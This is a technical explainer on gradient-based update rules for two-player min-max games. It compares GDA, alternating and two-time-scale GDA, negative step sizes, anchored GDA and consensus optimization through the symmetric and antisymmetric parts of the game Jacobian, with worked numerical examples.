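# Gradient update rules for min-max games, compared by their second-derivative terms

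## Two-player games, gradients and second derivatives

In a min-max game, one player chooses x to minimize a function f(x, y) and the other chooses y to maximize it. Machine learning has many such games, in which the players are neural networks and x and y are their weights. The obvious update rule is gradient descent-ascent (GDA), where the first player takes small steps down its gradient and the second takes small steps up its own. GDA often circles or diverges, even on a function as simple as f(x, y) = xy.

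Since 2017, researchers have proposed several corrections to GDA for training neural networks. Four of the best known are consensus optimization, symplectic gradient adjustment (SGA), optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA) and competitive gradient descent (CGD). They are based on different diagnoses of what goes wrong with GDA. But near any given point, each update is approximately the plain gradient step plus a few second derivatives of f multiplied by gradients, so we can compare them term by term.

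### A generator against a discriminator

The most familiar min-max game in machine learning is the generative adversarial network, or GAN. In *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues proposed training two networks at once. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as pictures. The discriminator takes a sample and outputs a probability that it came from the training data. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police.

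Let x be the generator's weights and y the discriminator's. Write G_x(u) for the generator's output on random input u, and p_y(s) for the probability that the discriminator gives to sample s. The objective, which *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) still states in its original form, is then

```
f(x, y) =  average of log p_y(s)               over real samples s
         + average of log(1 − p_y(G_x(u)))     over random inputs u
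```

A good discriminator makes f large by assigning high probabilities to real samples and low probabilities to generated ones. The generator's weights appear only in the second term, and f falls when the discriminator assigns high probabilities to generated samples.

In a more general game, the first player minimises a loss f(x, y) and the second minimises a separate loss g(x, y). A min-max game is the special case g = −f. GAN practice tends towards the general case. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* explains that the generator's gradient under f vanishes once the discriminator rejects generated samples with high confidence. The usual remedy is to have the generator minimise the average of −log p_y(G_x(u)) instead. This loss also falls as p_y rises, and its gradient stays strong, but a single f no longer describes the game.

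Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017) remark in *The Numerics of GANs* that people usually train such a variant. Recent work on language models does the same. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train a small "student" model as the generator, against a discriminator that distinguishes its answers from those of GPT-5-Chat. They write down a min-max game but update the student on the discriminator's raw score, which is not the function that the discriminator minimises. A follow-up, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), calls its version of this step the "standard non-saturating surrogate". The min-max theory is therefore exact only for a simplified version of what people train.

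### The game gradient and its Jacobian

Stack both players' variables into one vector z = (x, y). The game gradient v stacks the gradients of the two players' losses. Since the y-player's loss is −f, its half carries a minus sign. Differentiating v once more gives the game Jacobian J:

```
v = (  ∇_x f )        J = (  D_xx f    D_xy f )
    ( −∇_y f )            ( −D_yx f   −D_yy f )
```

The blocks D_xx f and D_yy f hold the pure second derivatives, each taken in one player's own variables. They describe the curvature each player faces when the other's variables are fixed. The blocks D_xy f and D_yx f, which are transposes of each other, hold the mixed second derivatives, taken once in x and once in y. They measure how much one player's move changes the other's gradient. Liang and Stokes (2018), in *Interaction Matters*, call the mixed block the interaction term.

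For an ordinary minimisation problem J would be the Hessian, the usual symmetric matrix of second derivatives. The minus signs in the lower row destroy that symmetry. Any square matrix still splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part A = (J − Jᵀ)/2, and Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, built their theory of games on this split. In a min-max game it comes out very cleanly:

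```
S = ( D_xx f      0    )        A = (    0      D_xy f )
    (   0      −D_yy f )            ( −D_yx f     0    )
```

The two off-diagonal blocks of J are negative transposes of each other, so they cancel in S and appear unchanged in A. S therefore contains all the pure second derivatives, and A contains all the mixed ones. An example used again below is f = (a/2)x² + cxy − (a/2)y², where x and y are single numbers. Its Jacobian has a in both diagonal entries and c and −c off the diagonal, so S depends only on a and A only on c.

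With separate losses, mixed derivatives can appear in both S and A. The lower left block of J is then D_yx g, which need not be related to D_xy f, so the off-diagonal block of S is half the sum D_xy f + D_xy g and that of A is half the difference. Vater, Foglia and colleagues (2025), in *A low-rank symplectic gradient adjustment method for computing Nash equilibria*, give an example with f = x² + 3xy and g = y² + 3xy. Here J has 2 on the diagonal and 3 elsewhere, so it is symmetric, A is zero and the interaction is entirely in S. At the origin neither player can gain by moving alone, yet gradient steps that start from (ε, −ε) diverge for every step size. The claim that a method "uses only A", and therefore only the interaction, holds for min-max games but not in general.

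### What the two parts do to distances

Take a resting point r, meaning a point where v = 0, and a small displacement d away from it. If both players take extremely small gradient steps, d moves with velocity −Jd. Half its squared length then changes at the rate

```
−dᵀJd  =  −dᵀSd − dᵀAd  =  −dᵀSd
```

The A term drops out because dᵀAd is a single number, so it equals its own transpose, but transposing A flips its sign. Ad is therefore always perpendicular to d, so A turns the displacement without changing its length. Only S changes the length, shortening the displacement where dᵀSd is positive and lengthening it where dᵀSd is negative. Vater and colleagues use the same calculation to motivate their notion of a stable equilibrium. The amount of turning depends on the game, but Feng, Ou and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*, argue that A should outweigh S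 in a typical zero-sum game, since otherwise the players are more or less minimising two separate functions.

The calculation is exact only for infinitely small steps. With a real step size η the new displacement is d − ηJd, and its squared length is

```
‖d‖² − 2η dᵀSd + η²‖Jd‖²
```

The last term is never negative, and A contributes to it. A bilinear game such as f = αxy has no pure second derivatives, so no S term pulls the players inward. Each GDA step follows the tangent of a circle and ends slightly outside it, so the players spiral outward. This effect grows with the square of the step size, so it matters little for tiny steps but a great deal for the larger steps people would like to take.

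### The eigenvalue test for convergence

The same convergence test applies to plain GDA and its corrections. An update rule turns the current point into the next one, z → F(z), and a resting point satisfies F(r) = r. (OGDA also needs the previous point, so its z stacks the two points into one longer vector.) Close to r, each step multiplies the displacement from r by a fixed matrix, the derivative F′(r). Its eigenvalues can be complex because J is not symmetric, so their "size" means the modulus. If every eigenvalue has size below 1, the rule converges to r from any start close enough to it, and each step eventually multiplies the distance to r by about the largest of those sizes. *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods* (Azizian, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2020) states this result as a classical theorem and credits it to Polyak. If some eigenvalue has size above 1, almost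 every small displacement grows.

For GDA, F(z) = z − ηv(z), so F′(r) = I − ηJ. An eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ is then an eigenvector of F′(r) with eigenvalue 1 − ηλ. That number is the multiplier. In the small example above λ = a ± ic, with the real part from S and the imaginary part from A, and

```
|1 − ηλ|²  =  (1 − ηa)² + η²c²
```

This is below 1 exactly when a is positive and η < 2a/(a² + c²). Mescheder and colleagues derive the same limit for a general eigenvalue. They note that, for a given real part, the largest safe step shrinks with the square of the ratio of the imaginary part to the real part.

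With a = c = 1, the limit is η < 1. Vater and colleagues plot a game with this same game gradient, starting at (1, 1). At η = 0.7 the multipliers have size 0.76 and the iterates spiral in. At η = 1 the size is exactly 1, and the iterates cycle forever through the four corners (±1, ±1). If a stays at 1 and the interaction rises to c = 10, the limit falls to about 0.02. Even the best step size then gives multipliers of size 0.995, so GDA needs about 139 steps to halve the distance.

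The test needs only a small extension to cover the corrected rules. Suppose a rule steps along M(z)v(z) instead of v(z), where the matrix M may contain second derivatives of f. Differentiating M may then produce third derivatives, but these drop out of the test because they multiply v, which is zero at r. The matrix to test is I − ηM(r)J(r), as Mescheder and colleagues show for invertible M. Near a resting point, a correction of this form therefore acts only through J.

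J also matters for the optimisers people use in practice. Most GAN studies use a descent-ascent version of Adam, an optimiser that smooths gradients over time and rescales each coordinate of the step. Feng and colleagues model it as a continuous flow and find that the flow's Jacobian at a local equilibrium is a quadratic polynomial in the Jacobian of plain gradient flow.

### Nash points and attracting points

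Convergence is useful only if the limit is a sensible solution. The usual standard is a local Nash equilibrium, a point where neither player can do better by slightly changing only its own variables. In symbols, f(x₀, y) ≤ f(x₀, y₀) ≤ f(x, y₀) for all x near x₀ and all y near y₀.

Second derivatives nearly determine whether a point where v is zero is a local Nash equilibrium. At every local Nash equilibrium, v is zero, D_xx f has no negative eigenvalue and D_yy f has no positive one. A point is guaranteed to be a local Nash equilibrium if v is zero, all eigenvalues of D_xx f are strictly positive and all those of D_yy f are strictly negative. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, call such a point a differential Nash equilibrium and note that almost all local Nash equilibria are of this kind. Liang and Stokes treat the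 weaker conditions, which allow zero eigenvalues, as equivalent to the definition, but some points that satisfy them are not equilibria. For example, f = x³ + xy, adapted from an example by Letcher and colleagues, satisfies them at the origin, although the x-player can lower f there by moving slightly to the left.

The strict conditions make S positive definite, so every eigenvalue of J has a positive real part. GDA with a small enough step then converges to the point if it starts nearby. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry state the corresponding result for gradient flow in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018), and they warn that the converse fails, since a stable point need not meet the strict conditions.

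A point is attracting if a given update rule returns to it after a small displacement. This depends on the rule and its step size as well as on f. Take f = x² + 2xy + y²/2, which fits a family of examples that Mazumdar and colleagues give. The origin is the worst choice for the y-player, who could raise f by moving either way. The Jacobian has rows (2, 2) and (−2, −1), and its eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 1.32i. Their real part is positive, so the origin is attracting under GDA for every η below 0.5.

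Only S changes distance directly, but the rotation from A can still determine where a rule ends up. Here S shrinks displacements in x at rate 2 and expands displacements in y at rate 1. Without A, the y part would grow. With A, the displacement keeps turning between the two directions, and the shrinking outweighs the growth overall.

Every stationary point solves the game if f is convex-concave, meaning convex in x for every fixed y and concave in y for every fixed x. At such a point, x is a global minimiser against the current y, and y is a global maximiser against the current x. Most convergence proofs assume that f is convex-concave. Objectives built from neural networks generally are not, so the theory is at best a guide to their local behaviour.

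### Signs, names and the phrase "second-order"

One convention holds from here on. The variable x minimises, y maximises, and every rule reads

```
new point  =  old point − η × (a direction)
```

GDA uses the direction v, so x steps down the gradient of f and y steps up it. A rule converges under small plain gradient steps only if the eigenvalues of J have positive real parts.

Much of the literature uses different sign conventions. Mescheder and colleagues let both players maximise and write the update as ascent, so their v is the negative of the one here and they look for eigenvalues with negative real part. Feng and colleagues minimise in x and maximise in y as above, but they take the Jacobian of the flow, which also reverses all the signs. Liang and Stokes use "SGA" for simultaneous gradient ascent, which is plain GDA, whereas the abbreviation now usually means symplectic gradient adjustment.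 Their proof that "SGA" diverges on bilinear games is therefore about GDA.

The four corrections all count as second-order in some sense, but they obtain their second derivatives in different ways. Consensus optimization, SGA and CGD compute them. None of the three has to write out J, which for a million weights would have a trillion entries. What they need are Hessian-vector products, that is, a matrix of second derivatives times a vector. For a vector u of the same length as x,

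```
(D_yx f) u  =  rate of change of ∇_y f(x + hu, y) in h, at h = 0
```

Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, describe how to compute this product with automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to a program step by step. One pass computes the gradient, and another differentiates it along the single direction u. According to Azizian and colleagues, such a product takes as much computation as two gradient evaluations. CGD needs more of these products per step than the other two methods because it also solves a linear system.

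Without automatic differentiation, one can approximate J times a vector by subtracting the gradients at two nearby points and dividing by h. OGDA does nearly the same thing when it adds the difference between the current and previous game gradients to the current one, since this difference is roughly J times the last step. Schäfer and Anandkumar observe that second derivatives therefore enter OGDA implicitly, though the algorithm never computes them.

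Whether to call a method first-order or second-order is a matter of taste. Azizian and colleagues call consensus optimization second-order. Schäfer and Anandkumar regard CGD as the proper first-order method for games, even though it uses mixed second derivatives, because they argue that a purely linear approximation of f leaves out the interaction between the players. GDA makes that linear approximation and uses no second derivatives in its update, although the eigenvalues of J still determine whether it converges.

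## Gradient descent-ascent, and repairs that keep plain gradients

In GDA both players step at the same moment, using the gradients at the current point:

```
new x  =  x − η ∇_x f(x, y)
new y  =  y + η ∇_y f(x, y)
```

Each step of gradient descent-ascent takes one gradient per player. Several repairs keep the computation low by changing the order of the moves, the step sizes or the direction of the updates, without computing second derivatives. If one of these repairs worked well enough in general, the more elaborate corrections would add little.

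### The outward spiral on f = xy

On f = xy the x-gradient is y and the y-gradient is x, so a GDA step multiplies the current point by a fixed matrix:

```
( new x )     ( 1  −η ) ( x )
( new y )  =  ( η   1 ) ( y )
```

The determinant is 1 + η², which means that each step enlarges areas by that factor. This particular matrix is a rotation combined with a uniform stretch, so the squared distance from the solution at the origin grows by the same factor from every starting point:

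```
(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)²  =  (1 + η²)(x² + y²)
```

*Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues, 2018) proves the corresponding growth for every bilinear game f = xᵀBy, with ησ in place of η. Here σ is the largest singular value of B, which is the strength of the strongest interaction.

A smaller step slows the growth but never reverses it. The distance doubles in about 139 steps at η = 0.1 and in about 14,000 at η = 0.01. Part of that improvement is only because smaller steps cover less ground. A full lap around the origin takes about 2π/η steps, and over one lap the distance grows by a factor of about e^(πη), an increase of 37% at η = 0.1 and 3% at η = 0.01.

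Shrinking the steps over time does not help either. If step number t has size 1/t, the players end up circling ever more slowly at 1.92 times their original distance from the equilibrium. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) cites an earlier proof that simultaneous updates drift away from the equilibrium of a zero-sum game even when the players use different or shrinking step sizes.

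### The largest safe step

Pure second derivatives can give the eigenvalues λ of J positive real parts. GDA then converges as long as η respects the limit from the eigenvalue test for every λ:

```
η  <  2 Re(λ) / |λ|²
```

Interaction affects this limit through |λ|². The limit is about 0.2 for λ = 0.1 ± i, but only about 0.002 for λ = 0.1 ± 10i, which has the same inward pull and ten times the rotation. The best step for a single pair of eigenvalues is half the limit, which gives a multiplier of size |Im(λ)|/|λ|. In the second case that size is 0.99995, so GDA needs about 14,000 steps to halve the distance.

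All eigenvalues share the same η, so one fast rotation limits the step size in every other direction. Suppose the same game also has a direction with λ = 0.1 and no rotation. On its own, that direction would allow a step size of 10, which reaches the solution in one step. At η = 0.001, the best step size for the rotating pair, halving the distance to the solution along that direction takes about 7,000 steps.

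Real GANs can have such eigenvalues. Mescheder and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for a small GAN that learned to reproduce eight clusters of points, and near the equilibrium most of these eigenvalues lay very close to the imaginary axis.

### Taking turns

The cheapest repair is to let the second player see the first player's move. In alternating GDA, x steps first and y then uses the gradient at the new x. Bailey and colleagues note that this is common practice in training neural networks anyway, since it saves the memory needed to hold the old weights. On f = xy the matrix for one round is

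```
( 1      −η   )
( η    1 − η² )
```

Its determinant is 1 − η² + η² = 1, so areas no longer grow. For η below 2, both eigenvalues have size exactly 1 and x² + y² − ηxy stays constant, so the players stay on an ellipse. With η = 1 and a start at (1, 0), they visit (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1) and (0, −1), then return to (1, 0) on the sixth round. Six steps of simultaneous GDA from the same point would take them to eight times their starting distance from the origin.

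Bailey and colleagues show that this cycling occurs in bilinear games generally, provided that √(η_xη_y) is below 2/α, where η_x and η_y are the players' step sizes and α is the strength of their interaction. They explain it using the continuous-time dynamics, in which the players orbit the solution with a conserved energy. Simultaneous GDA simulates this orbit crudely and adds energy at every step, whereas alternating GDA is the same as a method physicists use because it keeps the energy nearly constant.

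Circling is still not convergence. But alternation does much more for a game with even a little inward pull. Take again f = (a/2)x² + cxy − (a/2)y², whose eigenvalues are a ± ic. One round of alternating GDA has the matrix

```
( 1 − ηa            −ηc        )
( ηc(1 − ηa)    1 − ηa − η²c²  )
```

and the determinant is (1 − ηa)². The interaction c has cancelled. As long as the two eigenvalues are a complex pair, which requires η²c² < 4(1 − ηa), each has size 1 − ηa, just as if the players did not interact at all. With a = 0.1 and c = 10, alternating GDA can use η = 0.19. The multipliers then have size 0.981, and the distance eventually halves about every 36 rounds, instead of every 14,000 steps.

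This also happens in games with more than two variables. In the lecture slides *Differentiable Games*, Zhang (2021) compares the two rules on quadratic games in which every player's curvature is at least μ and J stretches no vector by more than a factor L. The best step size is μ/L² for simultaneous GDA and roughly 1/L for alternating GDA. When L is a thousand times μ, the alternating step is about a thousand times larger.

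Alternation also helps in games with constraints, such as rock-paper-scissors, where x and y are lists of probabilities and each player returns to the allowed set after every step. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) studies the average of all the points visited in T rounds. If the game has an equilibrium that gives every option a positive probability, the players' combined gain from deviating from this average falls in proportion to 1/T. For simultaneous GDA, the paper's numerical worst-case calculations suggest a slower rate of 1/√T. An average is a good answer in these games, but it is less useful for neural networks, because averaging the weights of several decent generators need not produce a decent one.

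Gidel and colleagues found a way to make the circling players converge without computing second derivatives. They add a momentum term β(current point − previous point) with a negative β, so that each step partly undoes the last one. Momentum normally has a positive β, which speeds up a player that keeps moving in one direction. On bilinear games, alternating updates converge with a suitable negative β, but simultaneous updates diverge for any β.

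### Different step sizes for the two players

Two-time-scale GDA gives the players constant but unequal positive step sizes, η_x and η_y. It appeals to people who train GANs, where the discriminator and generator often learn at different speeds.

Using different step sizes for x and y cannot stop the spiral on f = xy, because GDA diverges on every bilinear game and rescaling turns this case into another one. In the variables x/√η_x and y/√η_y, the unequal steps become equal steps of size 1, and the game is still bilinear, with interaction √(η_xη_y).

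Unequal steps do affect games with pure second derivatives, because the change of variables multiplies the x-player's curvature by η_x and the y-player's by η_y. In the earlier example f = x² + 2xy + y²/2, the origin attracts GDA with equal steps, although it is the y-player's worst choice. The x-player's curvature pulls inward with strength 2η_x, and the y-player's pushes outward with strength η_y. Once η_y exceeds 2η_x, the outward push is stronger and the origin stops attracting. A point that meets the strict conditions for a local Nash equilibrium has no outward push, so it attracts at every ratio of step sizes, provided both are small enough.

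A more general argument for a fast y-player is that if y moves quickly enough to stay close to its best reply, x is in effect descending max_y f(x, y), and minimising one function does not produce cycles. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) describes an influential guarantee of this kind. It allows f to be non-convex in x, but requires f to be concave in y and y to stay in a bounded set. GAN objectives generally fail the concavity condition. The guarantee also has to use a weaker notion of convergence than reaching a solution, because the iterates still spiral away on an unconstrained bilinear game.

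### Negative step sizes

Shugart and Altschuler defend plain gradients by changing only GDA's step sizes, which may vary over time, differ between the players and be negative. A player with a negative step size moves in the wrong direction, so x ascends f or y descends it.

The determinant shows why anyone would want this. On f = xy a step with sizes η_x and η_y has the matrix

```
( 1     −η_x )
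( η_y     1  )
```

with determinant 1 + η_xη_y. If every start is to end at the origin, areas must shrink, so in some steps the product η_xη_y has to be negative. That rules out non-negative step sizes. It also rules out equal ones, since η² is never negative, whatever the sign of η. Constant step sizes fail for a different reason. The eigenvalues are 1 ± i√(η_xη_y), so both have size above 1 if the product is positive. If it is negative they are real, and one of them is above 1. All three departures from ordinary practice are therefore necessary even on this one small game.

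Shugart and Altschuler's simplest schedule works in pairs of steps. In the first, η_x = h and η_y = −h. In the second, the signs are reversed. The matrix of the second step stands on the left, because it acts last:

```
( 1  h ) (  1  −h )     ( 1 − h²     0    )
( h  1 ) ( −h   1 )  =  (   0      1 − h² )
```

The off-diagonal entries, which caused the rotation, cancel, leaving a contraction straight towards the origin. With h = 0.5 and a starting point of (1, −1), the first step goes to (1.5, −1.5), which is 50% farther from the origin, and the second comes back to (0.75, −0.75). The paper calls this a slingshot. Each matrix stretches some directions by a factor of 1 + h, but the other matrix shrinks those same directions by a factor of 1 − h, and the product of the two factors is below 1.

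For f = xᵀBy, the same multiplication gives a matrix with diagonal blocks I − h²BBᵀ and I − h²BᵀB. Each singular value σ of B then has its own factor 1 − h²σ², and the schedule converges if h is below √2/σ for the largest σ. Varying h from pair to pair speeds up convergence. With the best sequence of h values, GDA matches the fastest worst-case rate that any method using only gradients can achieve on bilinear games.

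Shugart and Altschuler compare the pair of steps to parallel parking. A driver who wants to move a car sideways goes forward with the wheel turned one way and then back with it turned another. The forward and backward movements almost cancel, and what is left is a small shift in a direction in which the car cannot drive. Here both players first descend f together and then climb it together. Write z = (x, y), ∇f for the full gradient and H for the ordinary symmetric matrix of all second derivatives of f. The gradient at the halfway point is about ∇f − hH∇f, so

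```
z − h∇f + h(∇f − hH∇f)  =  z − h²H∇f
```

The steps of size h cancel, and a shift of size h² remains. This shift is in a direction that decreases ½‖∇f‖², half the squared length of the gradient, so the pair of steps moves both players towards a point where both players' gradients are zero. The rule therefore uses second derivatives, which GDA measures by comparing gradients at two points instead of computing them directly.

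Exact cancellation has a drawback. Suppose f depends only on x and equals x²/2 near the origin but |x| − ½ beyond a distance of 1. Far out the slope is constant, the forward and backward steps cancel completely, and x never moves. For general convex-concave games Shugart and Altschuler therefore leave some forward motion in. They toss a coin before each pair of steps:

| Coin | First step | Second step |
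|---|---|---|
| Heads | η_x = h, η_y = −h | η_x = 0, η_y = h |
| Tails | η_x = −h, η_y = h | η_x = h, η_y = 0 |

On average over the coin, the same kind of expansion gives

```
new z  ≈  z − (h/2) v − (h²/2) H∇f
```

The first correction to z is an ordinary GDA step of size h/2, and the second again makes the gradients smaller. Together they amount to one step of consensus optimization, which adds the gradient of ½‖v‖² to the game gradient. Since H∇f = Jᵀv, the equivalent step size is η = h/2 and the correction weight is γ = h. Consensus optimization lets the user choose η and γ freely, whereas here h fixes both.

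The convergence proof does not depend on this approximation. Suppose f is convex-concave, its gradients change by at most L times the distance moved, and h = c/L for a fixed positive c < 1/3. Then the expected squared gradient, averaged over the points reached after each of T pairs of steps, falls in proportion to 1/T. This guarantee covers the best point visited, but not necessarily the last. If f is also strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, the last point also converges, exponentially fast.

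The schedule is not yet a practical way to train a GAN. The useful shift in the fully cancelling schedule has size h², but any error in the two gradients is multiplied by h, so noise can easily outweigh the progress when h is small. Shugart and Altschuler expect this sensitivity, and their calculations show that rounding errors alone can ruin some orderings of the optimal step sizes on bilinear games. They leave noisy gradients and games that are not convex-concave as open problems, and GAN training involves both.

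The asymmetry between the players may be the more lasting idea. *Min-Max Optimization Is Strictly Easier Than Variational Inequalities* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) compares asymmetric rules, which may treat the players differently, with all symmetric rules, which combine past game gradients using the same weights for both players. On convex-concave quadratic games, the best worst-case bound for symmetric rules is about 2.6 times as large as for asymmetric rules. With strong convexity and concavity, symmetric rules need about 1.3 times as many steps. This is because a symmetric rule works through J, whose eigenvalues can lie anywhere in a half-disc of the complex plane, while an asymmetric rule can work through H, whose eigenvalues are all real. It is easier to make the error small along a line than over a region.

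### Anchoring to the starting point

Anchored GDA takes an ordinary GDA step and adds a pull back towards the start z₀:

```
new z  =  z − η_t v(z) + β_t (z₀ − z)
```

The pull has the same effect as adding (β_t/2η_t)‖x − x₀‖² to f and subtracting the same expression in y. This gives each player artificial curvature, which adds β_t/η_t to the diagonal of S and damps the rotation. It also changes the game slightly, and the solution of the changed game lies too close to the start. The schedule must therefore reduce the extra curvature to zero, but slowly enough for the damping to work.

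Ryu, Yuan and Yin proposed the method in 2019 and proved that the squared gradient falls as 1/t^(2−2p) for any chosen p between ½ and 1, always a little slower than 1/t. In April 2026 a team at Google DeepMind closed the gap. Surina, Suggala and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent*, use the schedule

```
η_t = 1 / (L √(t + m))        β_t = m / (t + m)        with m ≥ 2
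```

and prove that ‖v‖² at step t is at most a constant divided by t. An AI system found the proof without human help and wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The result holds for every convex-concave f whose gradients change at a rate of at most L. It concerns the last point, so the user does not have to average the points or search among them for the best one.

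The game f = xy shows where this rate comes from. Here L = 1, and the artificial curvature at step t is about m/√t. The solution of the modified game lies at about m/√t times the starting distance from the origin, and the players follow it inwards. The length of the gradient of xy equals the distance from the origin, so the squared length falls as m²/t. The players are sure to converge, but slowly. With m = 2, they need about 40,000 steps to reduce their distance from the origin to 1% of its starting value.

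Later the same month, Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent*, extended the proof to games with constraints or added penalty terms. They obtain the same rate, stated as 1/√T for the unsquared gradient. With constraints, the rate applies to a corresponding measure that accounts for the boundary. They also point out that faster rates are possible. Methods that combine anchoring with a gradient taken at a look-ahead point achieve 1/T, the best possible rate in general for methods that use only gradients.

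## Consensus optimization, which penalises the size of both gradients

Consensus optimization, which Mescheder and colleagues proposed in 2017, damps the rotation with a penalty that is smallest wherever the game gradient is zero. The penalty therefore doesn't move the game's resting points, and it can stay at full strength. Anchoring damps the rotation with artificial curvature that also moves the solution, so that curvature has to fade over time.

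The penalty is meant to enlarge the real parts of J's eigenvalues, because GDA needs tiny steps when they are small relative to the imaginary parts and fails when they are zero.

### The penalty and its two parts

The penalty is half the squared length of the game gradient:

```
L  =  ½‖v‖²  =  ½‖∇_x f‖² + ½‖∇_y f‖²
```

Both players add γL to their losses, so x minimises f + γL and y minimises −f + γL. The f terms still have opposite signs, but both players now also minimise the size of both gradients, which is why the method is called "consensus". The new losses don't sum to zero, so the modified game is not a min-max game.

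To find the gradient of L, move z by a small amount d. Then v changes by about Jd and L by about vᵀJd, which is the inner product of Jᵀv with d. Hence ∇L = Jᵀv, and the update is

```
new z  =  z − η (v + γJᵀv)
```

Transposing J leaves S alone and flips the sign of A, so Jᵀv = Sv − Av. Written out in derivatives of f, the direction has three parts:

```
         plain         mixed part             pure part
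x:       ∇_x f    +  γ (D_xy f) ∇_y f   +  γ (D_xx f) ∇_x f
y:      −∇_y f    +  γ (D_yx f) ∇_x f   +  γ (D_yy f) ∇_y f
```

The mixed part, −γAv, comes from each player reducing the other's gradient. On f = xy it equals γ(x, y), and subtracting it in the update pulls the players straight towards the origin. Each step multiplies the squared distance to the origin by (1 − ηγ)² + η². With γ = 1 and η = 0.5, the distance shrinks by 29% per step.

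The pure part, γSv, comes from each player reducing its own gradient. In a direction where f has curvature 3 for the x-player, the plain and pure parts add up to 1 + 3γ times the ordinary gradient, so x takes a longer step. If the curvature is −3, the factor is 1 − 3γ, which is negative once γ exceeds ⅓, and x then moves up f instead of down. *Towards a Better Understanding and Regularization of GAN Training Dynamics* (Nie and Patel, 2018) gives this as a reason to keep γ fairly small. This reversal can also make the method converge to points that are bad for both players.

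### Why minimising L alone does not work

Since L is zero exactly where v is zero, one could drop v and descend L alone. Near a resting point, the matrix to test would then be JᵀJ, which is symmetric, so there would be no rotation. *Last-iterate convergence rates for min-max optimization* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) proves that descent on L converges exponentially fast in several classes of games, including convex-concave games that meet a "sufficiently bilinear" condition.

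Replacing f by −f reverses v but leaves L unchanged, so L contains no information about which player minimises and which maximises. In f = y²/2 − x²/2, for example, the origin is the worst choice for both players. GDA moves away from it, but descent on L = ½(x² + y²) leads straight to it.

L can also have a minimum where v is not zero. If f = x + x³/3, the slope is 1 + x², so the x-player can always lower f by moving left. Descent on L stops at x = 0, where the slope reaches its minimum of 1.

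Mescheder and colleagues tried this simpler method and found that it worked poorly. Nie and Patel partly explain why. In a small GAN with a linear discriminator, f is concave in the generator's weights near the solution. The pure part then moves those weights in a direction that increases f, and the method has no plain gradient term to outweigh it.

Consensus optimization keeps v in the update, and γ sets the weight on the gradient of L relative to v. When γ is very large, the method is nearly gradient descent on L, with v as a small perturbation. Abernethy and colleagues use this view to prove that consensus optimization converges at rates similar to those of descent on L for some parameter settings.

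### Convergence near a local Nash equilibrium

The update multiplies v by I + γJᵀ, so the matrix to test at a resting point is J + γJᵀJ. For any real vector w other than zero,

```
wᵀ(J + γJᵀJ)w  =  wᵀSw + γ‖Jw‖²
```

At a local Nash equilibrium S has no negative eigenvalue, so the first term, wᵀSw, is at least zero. If J is invertible, Jw is not zero and the second term is strictly positive. Every eigenvalue of J + γJᵀJ then has a positive real part, so the method converges from nearby starting points for any γ > 0 if η is small enough. GDA lacks this guarantee because wᵀSw can be zero.

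Neural networks usually violate the invertibility condition. Many settings of the weights give the same function, so equilibria form continuous sets, and J has a zero eigenvalue along each set. According to *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018), the proof extends straightforwardly to this case, with convergence to the set rather than a single point.

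The same calculation shows what happens to the ratio of imaginary to real part. Let w be a complex eigenvector of J + γJᵀJ with length 1, and let w* be its conjugate transpose. The real part of its eigenvalue is w\*Sw + γ‖Jw‖², and the imaginary part has size |w\*Aw|. The penalty therefore contributes only to the real part, which gives

```
|imaginary part| / real part   ≤   1 / (c + γρ²/a)
```

Here c is the smallest value of w\*Sw/|w\*Aw| over all w, ρ is the smallest factor by which J stretches a vector, and a is the largest factor by which A stretches one. Increasing γ lowers the bound and can make the ratio as small as desired.

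The bound that Mescheder and colleagues published in 2017 has 2γρ² in place of γρ²/a. It leaves out the strength of the rotation, and it fails when the interaction is strong. In the example that follows, it gives a maximum ratio of 0.05, but the true ratio is 0.99. Their conclusion about large γ still holds.

### A fast rotation, and the price of a large γ

Take a game with

```
J  =  (  0.1    10  )
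      ( −10    0.1  )
```

The eigenvalues of J are 0.1 ± 10i, as in the earlier example, where GDA converged only for η below about 0.002 and took about 14,000 steps to halve the distance. JᵀJ is 100.01 times the identity, so γ = 0.1 adds about 10 to both real parts. The eigenvalues become 10.1 ± 10i, and the step limit rises to about 0.1. At η = 0.05, the distance halves about every two steps.

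Raising γ further can slow convergence in other directions. With γ = 1 the eigenvalues are about 100 ± 10i. The ratio has fallen to 0.1, but the eigenvalues are so large that the step limit is back down to 0.02. A step of 0.01 removes 90% of the distance for the rotating pair, but all other directions have to use the same step. If the game also has a direction with eigenvalue 0.1 and no rotation, halving the distance along it takes about 140 steps with γ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, and about 630 with γ = 1 and η = 0.01.

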